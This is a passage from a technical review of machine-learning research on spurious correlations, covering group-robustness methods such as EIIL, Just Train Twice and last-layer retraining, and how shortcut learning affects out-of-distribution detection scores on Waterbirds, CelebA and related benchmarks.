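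Much of EIIL's gain here came from reweighting examples, because each example in a small environment has more influence on the total loss. In a separate comparison, EIIL scored 79.8% with the IRM penalty and 69.2% without it, while IRM with random environments scored 17.6%. The researchers tried 20 settings for each method and picked the one with the best test score. Creager and colleagues say this makes the scores too optimistic, although the comparison between methods may still hold.

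On CivilComments, the two environments that EIIL inferred were the toxic and the non-toxic comments, so it had not discovered which identities the model performed poorly on. The reference model that did best in tuning gave the same answer for every comment, so its errors were all the comments with the other label. The gain of 5.4 points came from applying Group DRO to the two classes, which stops a model from having low accuracy on the rarer one.

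### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of reversed labels in Colored MNIST. Colour matches the label in 85% of the combined training data, so shape becomes the better predictor when fewer than 15% of labels are reversed.

With more than 20% reversed, EIIL did as well as IRM or better. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

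Suppose that 5% of labels are reversed and the reference model uses only shape. Its errors are then exactly the images with reversed labels. If EIIL separates these from the rest, shape always agrees with the label in one environment and never in the other. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both, because the dataset's makers assigned colours after reversing the labels. An invariant learner would therefore reject shape, the feature it should use, and keep colour, which is spurious.

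When the researchers replaced the reference model with one they had programmed to use colour, EIIL worked at every noise level. But this requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and a user who knew it could often label the groups directly.

Just Train Twice has a related weakness. If the first model has learned the core feature, many of its remaining errors may be mislabelled examples, and giving these more weight teaches the second model the wrong answers. Lahoti and colleagues observed the same problem when they flipped labels at random in the Adult data. ARL and DRO both got worse, and DRO deteriorated sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong, which was the group size they had set it for.

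*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images even without added noise. It also introduces a harder test, in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and the labels in other groups are unchanged. A method that looks for errors would find it very hard to tell such a mislabelled group from one the model had neglected.

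*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that people could misuse inferred group labels. If the groups are social, inferring them may partly recreate information that privacy rules were meant to withhold.

### Data balancing and last-layer retraining

Class balance appears to explain some of these gains. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested how well balancing works by itself. They balanced either classes or groups, by reweighting (sampling rare examples more often) or by subsampling (deleting examples until all classes or groups were the same size). For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times.

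The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first average is for models chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data (data held out for choosing settings). The second is for models chosen by average validation accuracy, which does not require group labels.

| Method | Training group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, no validation group labels |
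|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

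In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice did barely better than ERM. Much of the difference from the original study by Liu and colleagues comes from the baseline, since ERM's accuracy on CelebA was 47.2% in that study and 79.7% in this one. Idrissi and colleagues searched over early stopping and very strong weight penalties, both of which limit how many exceptions a network can memorise. Reweighting the classes, which needs no group labels in training, did better on average than Just Train Twice. Subsampling the classes did worse than ERM, perhaps because it can delete most of a rare group.

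Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of Group DRO on average. On Waterbirds, it kept only 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795, and still reached 89.1%. The networks were pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, which presumably helped. Even so, Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that use all the data use it poorly.

MultiNLI is an exception, and group DRO did 8.4 points better there than the next method. Negation words appear in relatively few sentence pairs, so a model cannot perform well using that shortcut alone, and balancing the groups discards a lot of useful data.

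*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* proposes a different use of a small balanced dataset. The method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, then replaces only the final layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction. It fits the new layer to validation data in which every group has the same number of examples. To use more of the data, it repeats the fit on 10 random balanced subsets and averages the results.

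The paper's experiments suggest that networks have often learned the core feature, as DFR requires. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, but 93.7% when the test images had a plain grey background. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained only on images where the background matched the type of bird. In the test that joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks, the core feature was harder to recover when the digit always matched the label, but easy once 1% of the training images broke the match.

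Retraining the last layer (DFR) raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These scores are close to those of Group DRO, but DFR needs group labels only for the validation data and takes much less compute. The comparison with Just Train Twice is not quite fair, because DFR trains on the group-labelled validation examples, while Just Train Twice uses them only to choose settings.

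Results on medical data are less reassuring. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR could improve worst-group accuracy but that the resulting models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Newer methods and the labels they still need

By 2025, these methods had become baselines, and newer methods had reported better scores than those of 2021. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice without using group labels. Its results were competitive with DFR's, and better on MultiNLI. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned its method and the competing methods under the same protocol, and achieved the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds,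 CelebA, a version of Colored MNIST and MetaShift, another image dataset.

It is harder to say which method is best now. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

Methods have improved in accuracy faster than they have reduced their need for group labels. In the 2025 comparison under a single protocol, every method used group labels to choose the final model, including those designed to work without them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice, EIIL and DFR as methods that need group labels for validation. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,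 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require group labels.

Liu and colleagues measured how much their method depended on group labels. When they chose its settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing settings this way favours long training with weak penalties, which leads to memorisation.

Idrissi and colleagues found similar results. Without group labels for validation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. ERM selected with these labels reached 73.5%, while Group DRO selected without them reached 65.6%, even though it had a group label for every training example. On these benchmarks, group labels for a small validation set helped more than group labels for the whole training set.

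Tuning may not need many labelled examples. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 validation images, but halving that number reduced its score to 76.0%. Labelling a hundred photographs is easy if the attribute is a visible background, but in lending the obstacle is legal. The US ban has exceptions for information needed to test compliance with fair-lending rules, but they don't settle whether a lender could use that information to choose a model.

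A validation set also helps only with the attributes that someone thought to label. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in the data. A model can therefore be equally accurate in every labelled group and still rely on an unlabelled shortcut, and it may do so more heavily after training has suppressed the labelled one. They also argued that the validation sets used to choose models rest on unrealistic assumptions about what will change after deployment. In Waterbirds, for example, the validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, as the test set does. Someone who did not know that backgrounds were the problem would have no reason to build such a set.

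## Controlled experiments on shortcuts and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

The methods tested so far aim to classify rare groups correctly, whereas a detector has to reject a boat instead of classifying it. Researchers usually build a detector from a trained classifier. Detection methods differ mainly in how they compute the score S(x) that they compare with the threshold.

### Output scores and feature scores

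Output scores use only the classifier's final numbers. A network with K classes computes K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the simplest score, the probability of the predicted class, or maximum softmax probability:

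S(x) = max over k of exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The energy score is log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), with the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Logits of (6, 1) and (1, −4) both give the first class a probability of 99.3%, but their energy scores are 6.0 and 1.0.

Feature scores use the network's internal activations. Let r(x) be the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method estimates the mean μ_k of these features for each class, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together. The score is minus the distance to the nearest class mean:

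S(x) = −min over k of √((r(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(x) − μ_k)).

The covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where training examples vary little. Gram-matrix scores instead measure how closely the correlations among features within each layer resemble those in the training data.

An example with one feature shows how the families of detection methods can give conflicting results. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The probability of the second class at x is then 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). An input at x = 10 gets a probability above 99.9999%, although it lies nine standard deviations from the nearest class mean. A familiar input at x = 0.1 gets 55%, although it lies 0.9 standard deviations from the nearest mean. Softmax probability reflects how clearly an input falls on one side of the class boundary, so a detector that flags low probabilities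 can accept the first input and flag the second.

Measuring distance avoids this error, but it may miss a boat on water, which can lie close to the waterbirds if many of the features describe the water.

### Spurious and non-spurious inputs

Ming and colleagues write each input as x = τ(z_inv, z_e). Here z_inv stands for the core features, such as beaks and claws, z_e for the features of the environment, and τ for the process that turns both into pixels. Combining class and setting gives four cases:

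| | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | gull on water: classify | gull indoors: classify (generalisation) |
| Unseen class | boat on water: spurious OOD | cat indoors: non-spurious OOD |

The spurious inputs in the Waterbirds tests were photographs of land and water from Places, the collection that also supplied the backgrounds. The task was therefore to detect that a bird was missing, which could be easier or harder than detecting another object, such as a boat, in its place.

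### Results on Waterbirds and coloured digits

Ming and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of training images. At 50%, the background carries no information about the label. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, with ERM and used the energy score to detect unfamiliar inputs. The non-spurious inputs came from SVHN, a set of house-number images, and two sets of general scenes, LSUN and iSUN. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs.

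| OOD inputs | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (land and water) | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN street numbers | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

The averages support both of the paper's main claims, that spurious inputs are harder to detect and that a stronger correlation makes detection worse, but the spread is wide. On spurious inputs, FPR95 rises by 14.5 points from the first column to the last, with almost all of the rise between 50% and 70%. This rise is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could account for it. The evidence is stronger for iSUN, where the rise of 37.7 points is about four times its standard error.

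The correlation also can't be the main reason the land and water scenes are hard to detect. The detector accepted 59.9% of them even with no correlation. They look much like the training images no matter how the birds and backgrounds are paired.

The result is cleaner on a second dataset, which shows the digits 0 and 1 on four background colours, two matched to each digit. The spurious inputs are other digits on the same colours. FPR95 on these inputs rose from 5.4% with no correlation to 30.5% when 90% of the digits appeared on their matching colours. The standard deviations were 1.8 and 10.4 points, small compared with the rise.

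Classification accuracy was a poor indicator of these changes. It stayed above 99.9% throughout on the coloured digits, and on Waterbirds it fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% while FPR95 on iSUN nearly tripled.

To check that the background was responsible, Ming and colleagues looked at which class the model assigned to the spurious inputs, which were water and land scenes with no bird in them. The model classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. This is direct evidence that the model used the background, and it doesn't depend on a detection threshold.

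### Bald men in CelebA

For CelebA, the label was grey or non-grey hair. The training set had 6,136 grey-haired men and 1,262 grey-haired women, with the counts swapped for other hair colours, so sex matched the label in 82.9% of images. Bald men were the spurious inputs because they are male but have no hair. FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men and 5.6% for street numbers, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 2.6 points. The model classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

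The gap of almost 66 points is far too large to be noise, but the two sets differ in more than the shared attribute. The images of bald men also show faces, photographed like the other faces, unlike the images of street numbers. Weakening the correlation to 70% barely helped, lowering FPR95 for bald men to 70.2%. Some bald men also have grey hair at the sides, so "grey" may be a reasonable answer for them.

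### Why some spurious inputs get high confidence

Ming and colleagues also proved that a classifier can satisfy the aims of invariant learning and still be as confident as you like about some spurious inputs. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The core features are Gaussian with mean yμ_inv and variance σ_inv², the same in every domain.
- The background features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which differ between domains.
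- There are no more training domains than background features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent.

Under these assumptions, a single feature z with mean yμ and variance σ² adds 2μz/σ² to the log odds that the label is 1. The best weight on a background feature therefore usually changes from domain to domain, which is how IRM is supposed to recognise a shortcut. But some combination of background features escapes this test. One can always find a direction p of length 1 and a positive number β such that

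p·μ_e/σ_e² = β for every training domain e.

This is one linear equation per domain, and p has at least as many coordinates as there are domains. The combined feature p·z_e then has the same best weight, 2β, in every training domain. It also helps predict the label, so a search for invariant features gives no grounds for dropping it. With two training domains and hundreds of background features, p would have many more coordinates than equations to satisfy.

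Now take an input from an unseen class whose core features are at right angles to μ_inv, so that they favour neither label. Only the background and the base rate remain:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2β p·z_e − log(η/(1 − η)))).

For any confidence c between 0 and 1, the classifier reaches exactly c when

p·z_e = (1/2β) · log(c(1 − η)/(η(1 − c))).

With equally common labels and β = 1, a confidence of 99% requires p·z_e to be about 2.3. If the variance is 1, p·z_e averages 1 for scenes like those behind waterbirds, and would exceed 2.3 in roughly one in ten of them. A classifier that used only core features would give all of these inputs a probability of 50%, the lowest confidence possible with two classes.

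The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but it doesn't say how common they are, so it cannot predict an FPR95.

The assumption about right angles also matters, because if a white hull looked enough like a gull, even a classifier that ignored the background could be confident. The proof covers only output probabilities, so it leaves open whether distances between features would detect the same inputs.

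### The dispute over feature scores

Ming and colleagues compared five scores on the same trained models. ODIN is an output score computed after rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input. Each cell gives FPR95 in percent for spurious inputs, then for non-spurious ones.

| Score | Waterbirds (70% match) | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 | 43.0 / 3.2 |
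| ODIN | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 | 38.1 / 1.9 |
| Energy | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 | 30.5 / 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 15.0 / 0.0 |
| Gram matrices | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 0.1 |

They concluded that feature scores generally do better. The evidence for this is very strong for non-spurious inputs but mixed for spurious ones, where both feature scores did much better on the digits but the energy score had the lowest FPR95 on bald men.

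Zhang and Ranganath found that the Mahalanobis score could do worse than output scores on spurious inputs, including on Waterbirds with a strong correlation. The Mahalanobis score performed poorly throughout but stayed fairly stable as the correlation grew, while output scores deteriorated and sometimes fell to chance or below.

They give three reasons why their numbers differ. Their CelebA task was to classify hair as blond or non-blond, results on Waterbirds depended on the random seed used to generate the images, and they took features from the penultimate layer, while Ming and colleagues combined all layers. The output scores roughly agree, though. With the energy score and a 70% match, AUROC on Waterbirds was 82.1% in one study and 81.0% in the other.

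Combining layers requires choosing a weight for each. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes a common method, which perturbs familiar images slightly, treats the results as artificial OOD data, and fits the weights that best separate them from the originals. Zhang and Ranganath avoided methods that use all layers because those methods typically need OOD examples for validation. The comparison is therefore partly between a score with extra tuning and one without.

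Zhang and Ranganath attribute the poor Mahalanobis results to features that describe the background whether or not it correlates with the label. Suppose only one feature separates birds from boats, and boats lie three standard deviations from the nearest class mean on average, with the same spread as the birds. Their squared distance is then larger by 9 on average. With that feature alone, the squared distance of a familiar bird averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so boats stand out. With 20 more independent background features on which boats and birds look alike, it averages 21 with a standard deviation of 6.5, so an extra 9 is easy to miss. Errors in estimating the Gaussians make boats even harder to detect.

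A larger comparison suggests that the choice of layer is not the whole story. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 11 existing scores on five datasets with spurious inputs. They used pretrained networks without training them further on each dataset. These are the AUROCs in percent for ResNet-50, where "nearest neighbours" is a feature score based on the distance to the closest training examples:

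| Dataset | Classes | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 90.2 | 98.6 |
| CelebA | 2 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 57.8 | 54.5 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 62.9 | 79.7 |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |

The Mahalanobis score used only the penultimate layer here, as in Zhang and Ranganath's tests, yet it beat softmax by 28 points on Waterbirds. With ResNet-18, the network Zhang and Ranganath used, it still led by 74.4% to 68.1%. One likely reason for the different result is that Zhang and Ranganath had trained their network further on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues found that this generally made detection worse, especially for feature scores. Ming and colleagues had also trained their network this way, but their score drew on earlier layers too,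 which may have kept more of the useful information.

The number of classes also matters. With two classes, softmax scores depend only on the difference between the two logits, while with 100 classes they retain much more of what the network computed. Zohrabi and colleagues tested this by computing both kinds of score from the same distances to class centres. Passing the distances through softmax made detection substantially worse on the two-class datasets and harmed it less on the others.

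None of the 11 scores did well on bald men, with AUROCs between 33.6% and 57.8% for ResNet-50. The task was to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and a confident "non-blond" may be the right answer for a bald man. The test's validity therefore partly depends on whether one accepts that bald men belong to neither class.

Feature scores also work much better on some networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the variation across 44 models to differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Mahalanobis method's Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection. *CORE* (2026) found that feature scores had the largest performance gap between convolutional networks, such as ResNet, and transformers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, in one test in *Out-of-Distribution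 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), which argues against building detectors from classifiers at all.

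## Experiments on whether training against shortcuts improves detection

If a detector accepts boats because the classifier behind it relies on water, a classifier that ignores water should give a better detector. In the first test of this idea, Ming and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds with five algorithms meant to resist shortcuts, including IRM and Group DRO, but detection barely improved. Zhang and Ranganath had more success with a different kind of training and explained why the earlier algorithms had made so little difference.

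### Reweighting and a penalty on background information

They adapted a method from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which had developed it to make models generalise. The first step is the reweighting described earlier, which divides a label's overall share of the data by its share on the example's background. On the full Waterbirds training set, the weights are:

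| Group | Images | Label's share overall | Label's share on this background | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 76.8% | 98.4% | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 76.8% | 14.8% | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 23.2% | 1.6% | 14.7 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 23.2% | 85.2% | 0.27 | 288 |

The 56 waterbirds on land now make up 17.2% of the total weight, up from 1.2%. Zhang and Ranganath also rescaled the weights so that both kinds of bird counted equally, which would bring the weight of a waterbird on land to about 32. Their versions of the dataset had weaker correlations (bird and background matched in 70% or 90% of images), so their weights were less extreme.

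Reweighting is all they do for output scores. Feature scores need more, because a network's features can describe the background even if its final layer ignores it. For these scores, they minimise

weighted loss + λ·I(A; r(X), Y).

The second term is the mutual information, which measures how much information the features r(X) and the label together give about the attribute, here the background. To estimate it, another network, the critic, learns to predict the background from the features and the label. The penalty is the average of log(q/p), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the true background and p is that background's share of the data. With two equally common backgrounds, the penalty is zero if the critic always gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.37 if it always gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time.

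An example in their appendix shows how detection can suffer if the critic is not given the label. Suppose a core feature c and a background feature b both vary evenly between 0 and 1 among familiar inputs, while c lies between −1 and 0 for an unseen class. A network could compute c + b and subtract 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. For familiar inputs, the result is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every background, so a critic given only the result cannot infer the background. But half of the unseen inputs also get a value between 0 and 1, even though c alone would separate the two sets perfectly. The label in this example is c, and a critic that is also given c can work out b from the result, so the penalty discourages this feature.

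### Results by dataset and score

Zhang and Ranganath tested the method on coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA. The table shows how detection of spurious OOD inputs changed compared with ERM. The last column gives accuracy on test data with no correlation between label and attribute, for models trained on data where the two matched 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Softmax score, after reweighting | Mahalanobis score, after reweighting and penalty | Accuracy, ERM / reweighting |
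|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | better | no improvement | 48.9% / 75.9% |
| Waterbirds | better | better | 89.4% / 90.9% |
| CelebA | better | better at 70% match, unclear at 90% | 84.7% / 89.0% |

The digits are unusual because the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. ERM therefore relied on colour, and its accuracy fell to chance once colour stopped being informative. The reweighted model did about as well as the digit allows. The imperfect match may also explain the poor Mahalanobis result. Each label covers both 0s and 1s, so the features of a class form two clusters, and the class mean falls in the empty space between them.

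On Waterbirds with a 70% match, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%. Zhang and Ranganath call this statistically significant, but the gain is only about twice its standard error. The general pattern held for all four random seeds they used to generate the images.

They conclude that classifiers which generalise well across spurious correlations also yield good output-based detection, but detection can improve even when generalisation does not. In the 70% version of Waterbirds, reweighting improved detection while leaving accuracy on balanced test data almost unchanged (93.1% before and 92.9% after).

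The effect of training also depends on the detection score. When the OOD inputs were street numbers and the Waterbirds match was 90%, reweighting raised the softmax score's AUROC from 91.5% to 96.3%. Adding the penalty cut it to 69.8%, while the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 99.0% to 100%. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that the penalty makes training harder and produces a worse classifier.

The penalty did not remove the background from the features either. On the same data, a separate classifier could recover the background from the features with an AUROC of 93.5% after ERM, 92.7% after reweighting and 74.5% with the penalty. Reweighting therefore improved the network's output scores even though its features still encoded the background almost completely. Those scores seem to depend on whether the final prediction uses the background.

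The method needs information about the attribute, but this doesn't have to come from labels. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image in place of the background label gave comparable results. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) similarly uses corrupted images, replacing the label's frequency on each background with the prediction of a model given only the corrupted version. Researchers still have to guess what kind of shortcut to expect, since the border of an image would contain little information about hair colour or sex. The penalty also takes a lot of computation, because the critic needs retraining after every step of the main network.

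### Why domain generalisation training had not helped

In Ming and colleagues' experiments, the five algorithms had AUROCs between 81.1% and 82.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.0% for ERM. Zhang and Ranganath attribute these small gains mainly to the choice of domains. Each background served as one domain, partly because the software required every class to appear in every domain.

Using the two backgrounds as groups makes Group DRO ineffective. On the full training set, the background rule has an error rate of 1.6% on land and 14.8% on water. The worst group's error rate is therefore only 14.8%, so training does little to discourage the rule. If the groups are the four combinations of bird and background, the worst error rate is 100%. With backgrounds as groups, Group DRO protects the model against changes in the proportions of land and water images, but not against changes in which birds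 appear on each.

IRM and risk extrapolation identify relationships that change between domains, but here each background occurs in only one domain. The model can learn one rule for water and another for land without violating any constraint, as with the hospital tokens in the pneumonia example. These methods need domains in which the same backgrounds appear with different proportions of waterbirds.

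Adversarial training, by contrast, removes too much. Without reweighting, the marginal version discards information about the bird along with the background. The label-conditional version discards less, but it still removes every feature whose distribution within a class depends on the background, even helpful ones. Zhang and Ranganath show that, for some sets of domains, the resulting predictor is never better than the reweighted one and sometimes worse.

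Even with the right four groups, Group DRO might not produce the best detector. It concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, which may leave the model less confident than it could be on the others. A detection score based on the model's outputs works best when the model is confident on all familiar inputs.

The classifiers in the earlier experiments probably still relied on the background, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against the idea that training against shortcuts improves detection. The comparison doesn't prove that reweighting is better than Group DRO, because reweighting's lead of 3.9 points is only about 1.4 times the standard error.

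### Separate averages for rare groups

Zohrabi and colleagues developed SPROD, a method that needs neither attribute labels nor further training. It rescales each feature vector from a pretrained network to length 1 and then proceeds in three stages.

1. Average the features of each class. These averages are called prototypes.
2. Classify every training example by its nearest prototype. Within each class, replace the single prototype with one for the correctly classified examples and one for each wrong class that the others were mistaken for.
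3. Reassign each example to the nearest prototype of its own class, then recompute the averages.

The detection score is the negative of the distance to the nearest prototype. With two classes, there are at most four prototypes, ideally one for each group.

A simplified example shows why this could help. Suppose one feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another is 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. If 95% of birds match their background, the average waterbird is at (1, 0.9) and the average landbird is at (−1, −0.9). An empty lake at (0, 1) is 1.0 away from the waterbird average, while a waterbird on land, at (1, −1), is 1.9 away, so any distance threshold that accepts this bird also accepts the lake.

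The rare bird is 2.0 from the landbird average, so a little variation makes stage 1 misclassify many birds like it. Stage 2 gives the misclassified birds their own average, and stage 3 adds the similar birds that stage 1 classified correctly. With a prototype at (1, −1), the rare bird is closer to a prototype than the lake is.

SPROD's second stage was inspired by Just Train Twice, which also treats a model's errors as a sign of a neglected group. SPROD uses these errors to describe the familiar data better but doesn't change the network, so the background remains in the features. It presumably shares the weakness of other error-based methods, since mislabelled or unusual examples can also get their own prototypes.

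The comparison used the 11 existing scores and five datasets mentioned earlier, with five runs each. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Animals MetaCoCo holds out two of its 26 animal classes, and those two share backgrounds with the rest. Spurious ImageNet shows objects such as bird feeders without the animals that usually appear with them. All values are percentages for ResNet-50.

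| Dataset | AUROC, SPROD | AUROC, best rival | FPR95, SPROD | FPR95, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8 | 98.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| CelebA | 61.6 | 57.8 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| UrbanCars | 97.4 | 91.8 | 19.0 | 39.0 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Spurious ImageNet | 85.3 | 85.2 | 58.0 | 52.6 |

On average, SPROD beat the second-best method, nearest neighbours, by 4.7 points of AUROC and 9.3 points of FPR95. The published version by Zohrabi and colleagues gives 4.8 and 9.4. The best competing method varied by dataset, and SPROD's average AUROC lead over the best one on each dataset is only 2.0 points. UrbanCars accounts for half of the FPR95 gain over nearest neighbours.

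SPROD's main advantage is that it does fairly well everywhere, which matters to someone who can't test a detector on the inputs it will receive. But on Waterbirds, nearest neighbours did almost as well without any correction for shortcuts, and on CelebA, SPROD still accepted 93.7% of the bald men. The main comparison also leaves out the stage 1 averages on their own, so it doesn't show how much the later stages contribute.

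### Scoring parts of the image separately

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoOD, a method that breaks each object into parts. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as a bird's head and wings. CoOD then locates each part, blurs the rest of the image and measures how well the part matches its description. CoOD also scores whether the parts are arranged as they are in familiar images, to detect objects such as a cup with its handle inside.

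They offer a statistical reason to keep the background out of the part scores. Suppose there are four parts, and each part's score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 lower on OOD inputs than on familiar ones. If the scores vary independently, their sum averages 4 lower on OOD inputs and has a standard deviation of 2, so the two kinds of input are two standard deviations apart. If a shared background makes all four scores rise and fall together, the sum has a standard deviation of 4, so the two kinds of input are only one standard deviation apart, the same as with a single part.

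The hardest standard test used CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with half the species in each broader category held out. CoOD had an FPR95 of 22.7% with the basic CLIP model, compared with 70.5% for the best competing detector. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, CoOD had 18.6%, and the best competitor that did not use descriptions of possible OOD inputs had 35.6%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the list of parts, which describes what a familiar bird should look like, rather than from suppressing the background. A faster variant of CoOD uses the same list but compares the parts with the whole image, without blurring. Its FPR95 was 31.7% on CUB and 17.9% on ImageNet, where it did slightly better than the full method. It processes 85 images per second, against 1.5 for the full method. The experiments did not vary the correlation between background and label,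 so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no improvement of this kind can make a classifier a reliable detector. An output score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and a feature score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training. Neither score measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a model only to separate known classes does not require it to learn this.

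Their simplest experiment involves no obvious shortcut. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The task had not required features that separate cats from dogs, so the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. This overlap explains the near-chance Mahalanobis result mentioned earlier.

To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on both familiar and OOD features. On difficult datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two. They call its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear detector or one that uses earlier layers might do better. But ordinary detectors don't have the oracle's OOD examples.

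They found a second source of error in features that don't help separate the two kinds of input. Using OOD examples to select the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what OOD inputs the detector will receive.

Output scores confused some familiar images with OOD ones, and some OOD images with familiar ones. Models are unsure which label to give ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects, and output scores separated these familiar images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures got scores indistinguishable from those of familiar images. Across 14 models, output scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

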